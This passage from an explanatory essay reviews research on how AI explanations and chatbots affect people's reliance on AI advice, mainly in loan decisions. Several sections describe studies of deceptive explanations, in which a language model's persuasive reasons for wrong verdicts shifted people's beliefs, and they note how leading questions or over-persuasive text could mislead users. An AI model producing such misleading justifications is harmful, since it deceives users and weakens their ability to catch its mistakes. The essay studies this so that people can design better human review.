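| Chatbot with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
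| Chatbot with the user's own criteria | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

The results resemble the invented example. All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without, and gave up right answers significantly more often. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Only the chatbot with buttons significantly raised relative AI reliance compared with no explanation, and the overall test behind that result missed the stricter threshold He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Every group did worse than the AI alone, which was right 70% of the time.

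Explanations had a clearer effect than conversation did. The chatbot with buttons didn't differ significantly from the dashboard on any measure of reliance. The GPT-4 chatbot differed significantly on one measure, with its users keeping 11% of their right answers, compared with 29% for dashboard users. GPT-4 chatbot users were also significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the facts that most influenced the model.

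There are three reasons for caution about the GPT-4 result. He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up, outside their registered plan, so it may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The chatbot also let people ask questions freely and answered in fluent prose, and the experiment can't show which feature mattered. Finally, the AI made only three mistakes, so each person's self-reliance score came from at most three cases. Averages of such scores are rough and can't be added up like the counts in the invented example.

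The GPT-4 group asked 1,946 questions. About 40% were suggested ones, but some people asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. The answer could feel like a second opinion, even if the chatbot had only the first AI's prediction and explanations of it.

He et al. found no significant difference between conversation and a dashboard in users' understanding or trust, although they write in their abstract that conversation can improve both more than a dashboard does. Trust rose significantly on only one of three scales, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, and only in comparison with no explanation.

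They suggest that people overestimated how well they understood the AI, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly. Participants also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Someone who always copied the AI would be wrong 30% of the time, so catching every mistake would earn them at most an extra 0.3 × 5p = 1.5p per case, or about seven seconds' pay at the study's rate of about £8 an hour. A loan officer whose bank loses thousands on a bad loan might check more carefully. Still, haste alone can't explain the result, because the GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the group without explanations and kept the fewest right answers.

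Understanding the model better didn't protect people from its mistakes either. He and colleagues compared the three facts each person considered most important with the model's own ranking. People whose choices were closer to the model's made more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but were less likely to keep their own answer when it was right (−0.30). Part of this may be circular, since people who adopt the AI's reasons will tend to adopt its answers too. Still, the result suggests that people who score well on a test of how a model works may not catch its mistakes.

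### A second study with the same numbers

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, made a similar comparison in a very different setting. Their AI searches network and flight data for cyberattacks on drones. They recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning and split them evenly between no explanation, a dashboard, and a chatbot built on the language model Llama 3.1. Each person reviewed 20 alerts; the AI had judged 14 correctly and 6 wrongly. Some of the wrong verdicts came with high confidence, so that people couldn't just follow the confident ones.

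Agreement with the AI rose from 0.74 without explanations to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chatbot. In the same order, relative self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and 0.11, and accuracy was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71. People rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), but their trust was almost identical (4.23 against 4.20).

The reliance figures in Nguyen and colleagues' drone study are the same as those in He's loan experiment. For agreement, switching and both relative measures, every average and standard deviation matches those of He's groups with no explanation, the dashboard and GPT-4, to two decimal places. The test statistics match too, although He compared five groups and Nguyen and colleagues compared three. For self-reliance, both papers report a test statistic of 38.26. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives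 about 38 for He's 306 people but only about 11 for 57 people in three groups. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite He's experiment. Unless someone can explain the match, the drone study adds no evidence on reliance and shouldn't be counted as a replication.

### Why higher trust is a poor sign of success

Many studies of explanations report only questionnaire answers. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people played a loan approval game with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with more detail, and 4.22 when people could explore counterfactuals interactively. The software logged people's decisions, but the published results cover only their ratings, so they can't show whether people relied on the more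 accurate system more than the other.

The study also had only 15 people across four groups. Sunny considers this enough to detect medium-sized effects, but He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 people for the same number of groups and a similarly strict threshold. Sunny also observed that people were more accepting of the flawed AI when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If this held up, it would be worrying, because a lender could make a bad model more popular by adding a "what if" tool without improving the model.

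*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. It concludes that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor.

People who trust a system more tend to follow it more, including when it is wrong. In He's experiment, trust correlated at 0.15 with relative AI reliance and at −0.20 with relative self-reliance. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and trust had almost no correlation (0.03) with accuracy when the person and the AI first disagreed. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) likewise cautions that higher self-reported trust doesn't necessarily come with better reliance, and favors judging people by their decisions.

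A high trust score might mean that people have stopped checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more when deciding, while those who said they relied on it less used the underlying evidence more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

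### What explanations add to joint performance

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of decisions rather than attitudes. It combines 33 experiments from 27 papers in which people chose between options and each choice was right or wrong. People with an AI's advice and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person with help would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time.

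Most of that benefit seems to come from the advice itself. People who saw an explanation along with the AI's advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). This means a randomly chosen person from the first group would outscore one from the second about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

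An average gain near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations changed many decisions, about half of them for the worse. In the invented example, 11 changed decisions added only one correct answer. Haag measured performance but not reliance, so we can't tell from the analysis which happened. The second possibility looks closer to He's results, in which reliance changed a lot and accuracy changed little.

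### Good explanations for wrong answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when an AI gives a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, which was a justification rather than a mechanism explanation.

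A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the reason increased the effect by a bit less than half. An assistant can mislead people in this way without inventing facts. Danry and colleagues describe a scenario in which an assistant supports the claim that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change by naming two processes that manufacturers really use. There is no evidence that either process causes significant emissions, but a reader who looked them up would find that they exist.

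The paper's main claim is that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and part of the gap may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison between explanations and bare verdicts is better evidence, because there the AI pushed people in the same direction whether or not it gave a reason.

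*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the work, also covers trivia questions. The answer key is wrong for at least one of them. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

That version also reports that people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to question their first answer, were no better at resisting the deception. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. But people believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, when the reason given wouldn't have proved the verdict even if the reason were true.

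These explanations were single messages, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a conversation would have. A chatbot that could answer objections might fix the flaws that let people recognize the weaker arguments. Mathur and Desai raise the opposite concern, that an explanation poorly suited to its audience may lead people to trust a system less than it deserves and stop using it.

### Asking for the person's answer first

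An officer who answers before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with, but this doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. He and colleagues asked every group to answer first, and people with explanations still gave up most of their right answers. The chatbot that reminded people of their own criteria brought no significant improvement either. Answering first is still needed to measure reliance, and it may help a little.

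Stronger measures seem to work better. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices that tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which limit access to the AI's recommendation so that people have to think for themselves. These significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found them more demanding. The extra effort could make them fail in practice, because a loan officer with 60 applications a day may look for a way around any step that slows down every case. A bank could reserve such steps for large loans, or for refusals that the applicant can't easily undo.

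In another approach, the AI asks whether a claim follows from its evidence instead of stating that it doesn't. Danry and colleagues report that these questions helped people spot logically flawed statements better than explanations from a system that was always correct did. They also point out that a deceptive system could use leading questions, which might be harder to recognise as deception.

### Showing uncertainty

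If an AI gives its confidence with each answer, people can save their effort for the doubtful cases. This works only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low, and *Are You Really Sure?* cautions that confidence may not directly represent correctness.

The ten loan applications in He's study show how an AI's confidence can mislead people about when to rely on it. The AI had high confidence in two of its three wrong answers, and it was right in two of the three cases the researchers had picked for its low confidence. A participant who followed every answer except the low-confidence ones would have missed two of the three mistakes and questioned two correct answers. The researchers selected these cases on purpose, so they aren't typical, and confidence might be a much better guide on a bank's ordinary applications. The bank can use its records to check whether about 90% of the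 predictions made with 90% confidence were right.

Showing a loan officer "70% likely to default" also leaves them with the hard task of working out what to check. A more useful warning would name the source of the doubt, for example that the training data included few self-employed applicants, or that the model can't distinguish a missed payment from a recording error.

The AI could also adjust its explanations to the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, since people are then likely to dismiss good advice and may also read an explanation more critically. The system would have to estimate the user's trust from moment to moment. If it mistook high trust for low trust, it would give persuasive text to someone who may already trust it too much.

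### Making mistakes cheap to check

People are more likely to check a recommendation if checking is quick. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant because of two missed payments. A fluent paragraph about "a pattern of unreliable repayment" gives the officer nothing to verify. A list of the two payments, each with a date and a link to the bank's record, would let the officer see in under a minute that one of them was the bank's own error. This kind of explanation takes more work to build, because the lender has to connect it to the original records. It also catches only some mistakes, since the officer can't use the records to judge whether 1.5 points is a fair penalty for a missed payment.

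An easy way to check an answer helps only if people use it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's assistant Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Copilot's citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but people didn't feel a need to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which can show whether it reported them correctly but not whether they are right. Mistakes in these tasks would have done the participants very little harm, and most people would probably check more before lending money.

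Links to records may also mostly help officers who are already sceptical, since the 2026 study of varied explanations suggests that people use the evidence mainly when they already doubt the AI. A bank could require the officer to confirm one record before a refusal goes out, though this would add some work to every refusal.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations don't necessarily make people rely on AI too much. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that they can reduce over-reliance, in a paper that both He and Danry cite. Le and colleagues greatly reduced it by showing people evidence about house prices without a recommendation. Unlike a verdict alone, an explanation also gives people reasoning they can object to, and Danry's participants could reject bad arguments only because they had seen them.

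Explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI if they are less convincing when the AI is wrong. Suppose the officer with 100 applications switches to the AI's answer only when an explanation convinces them. If the explanations are convincing in 27 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and in 3 of the 10 where only the AI is wrong, the officer makes 50 + 27 + 7 = 84 correct decisions, more than either the officer or the AI could make alone. A high rate of agreement isn't a fault in itself, since the officer here agrees with the AI in 90 cases, more often than when given the persuasive explanation.

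Now suppose a language model rewrites the explanations until they are convincing in 9 of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong. The officer still switches to the AI's answer in 27 of the 30 cases but keeps the original decision in only 1 of the 10, and the number of correct decisions falls to 78. The officer would then do better to copy the AI every time, and the bank would have little reason to ask for a review.

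A lender could measure this gap before putting a chatbot into use. It would take past applications with known outcomes, including many that the model got wrong, and record how often the explanations convince its officers when the model was right and when it was wrong. If the rates are equal, the explanations don't help officers decide when to overrule the model, even if they read well. The lender should repeat the test after any change to the chatbot's writing style, because a clumsy sentence may be worth keeping if it makes an officer check the record.
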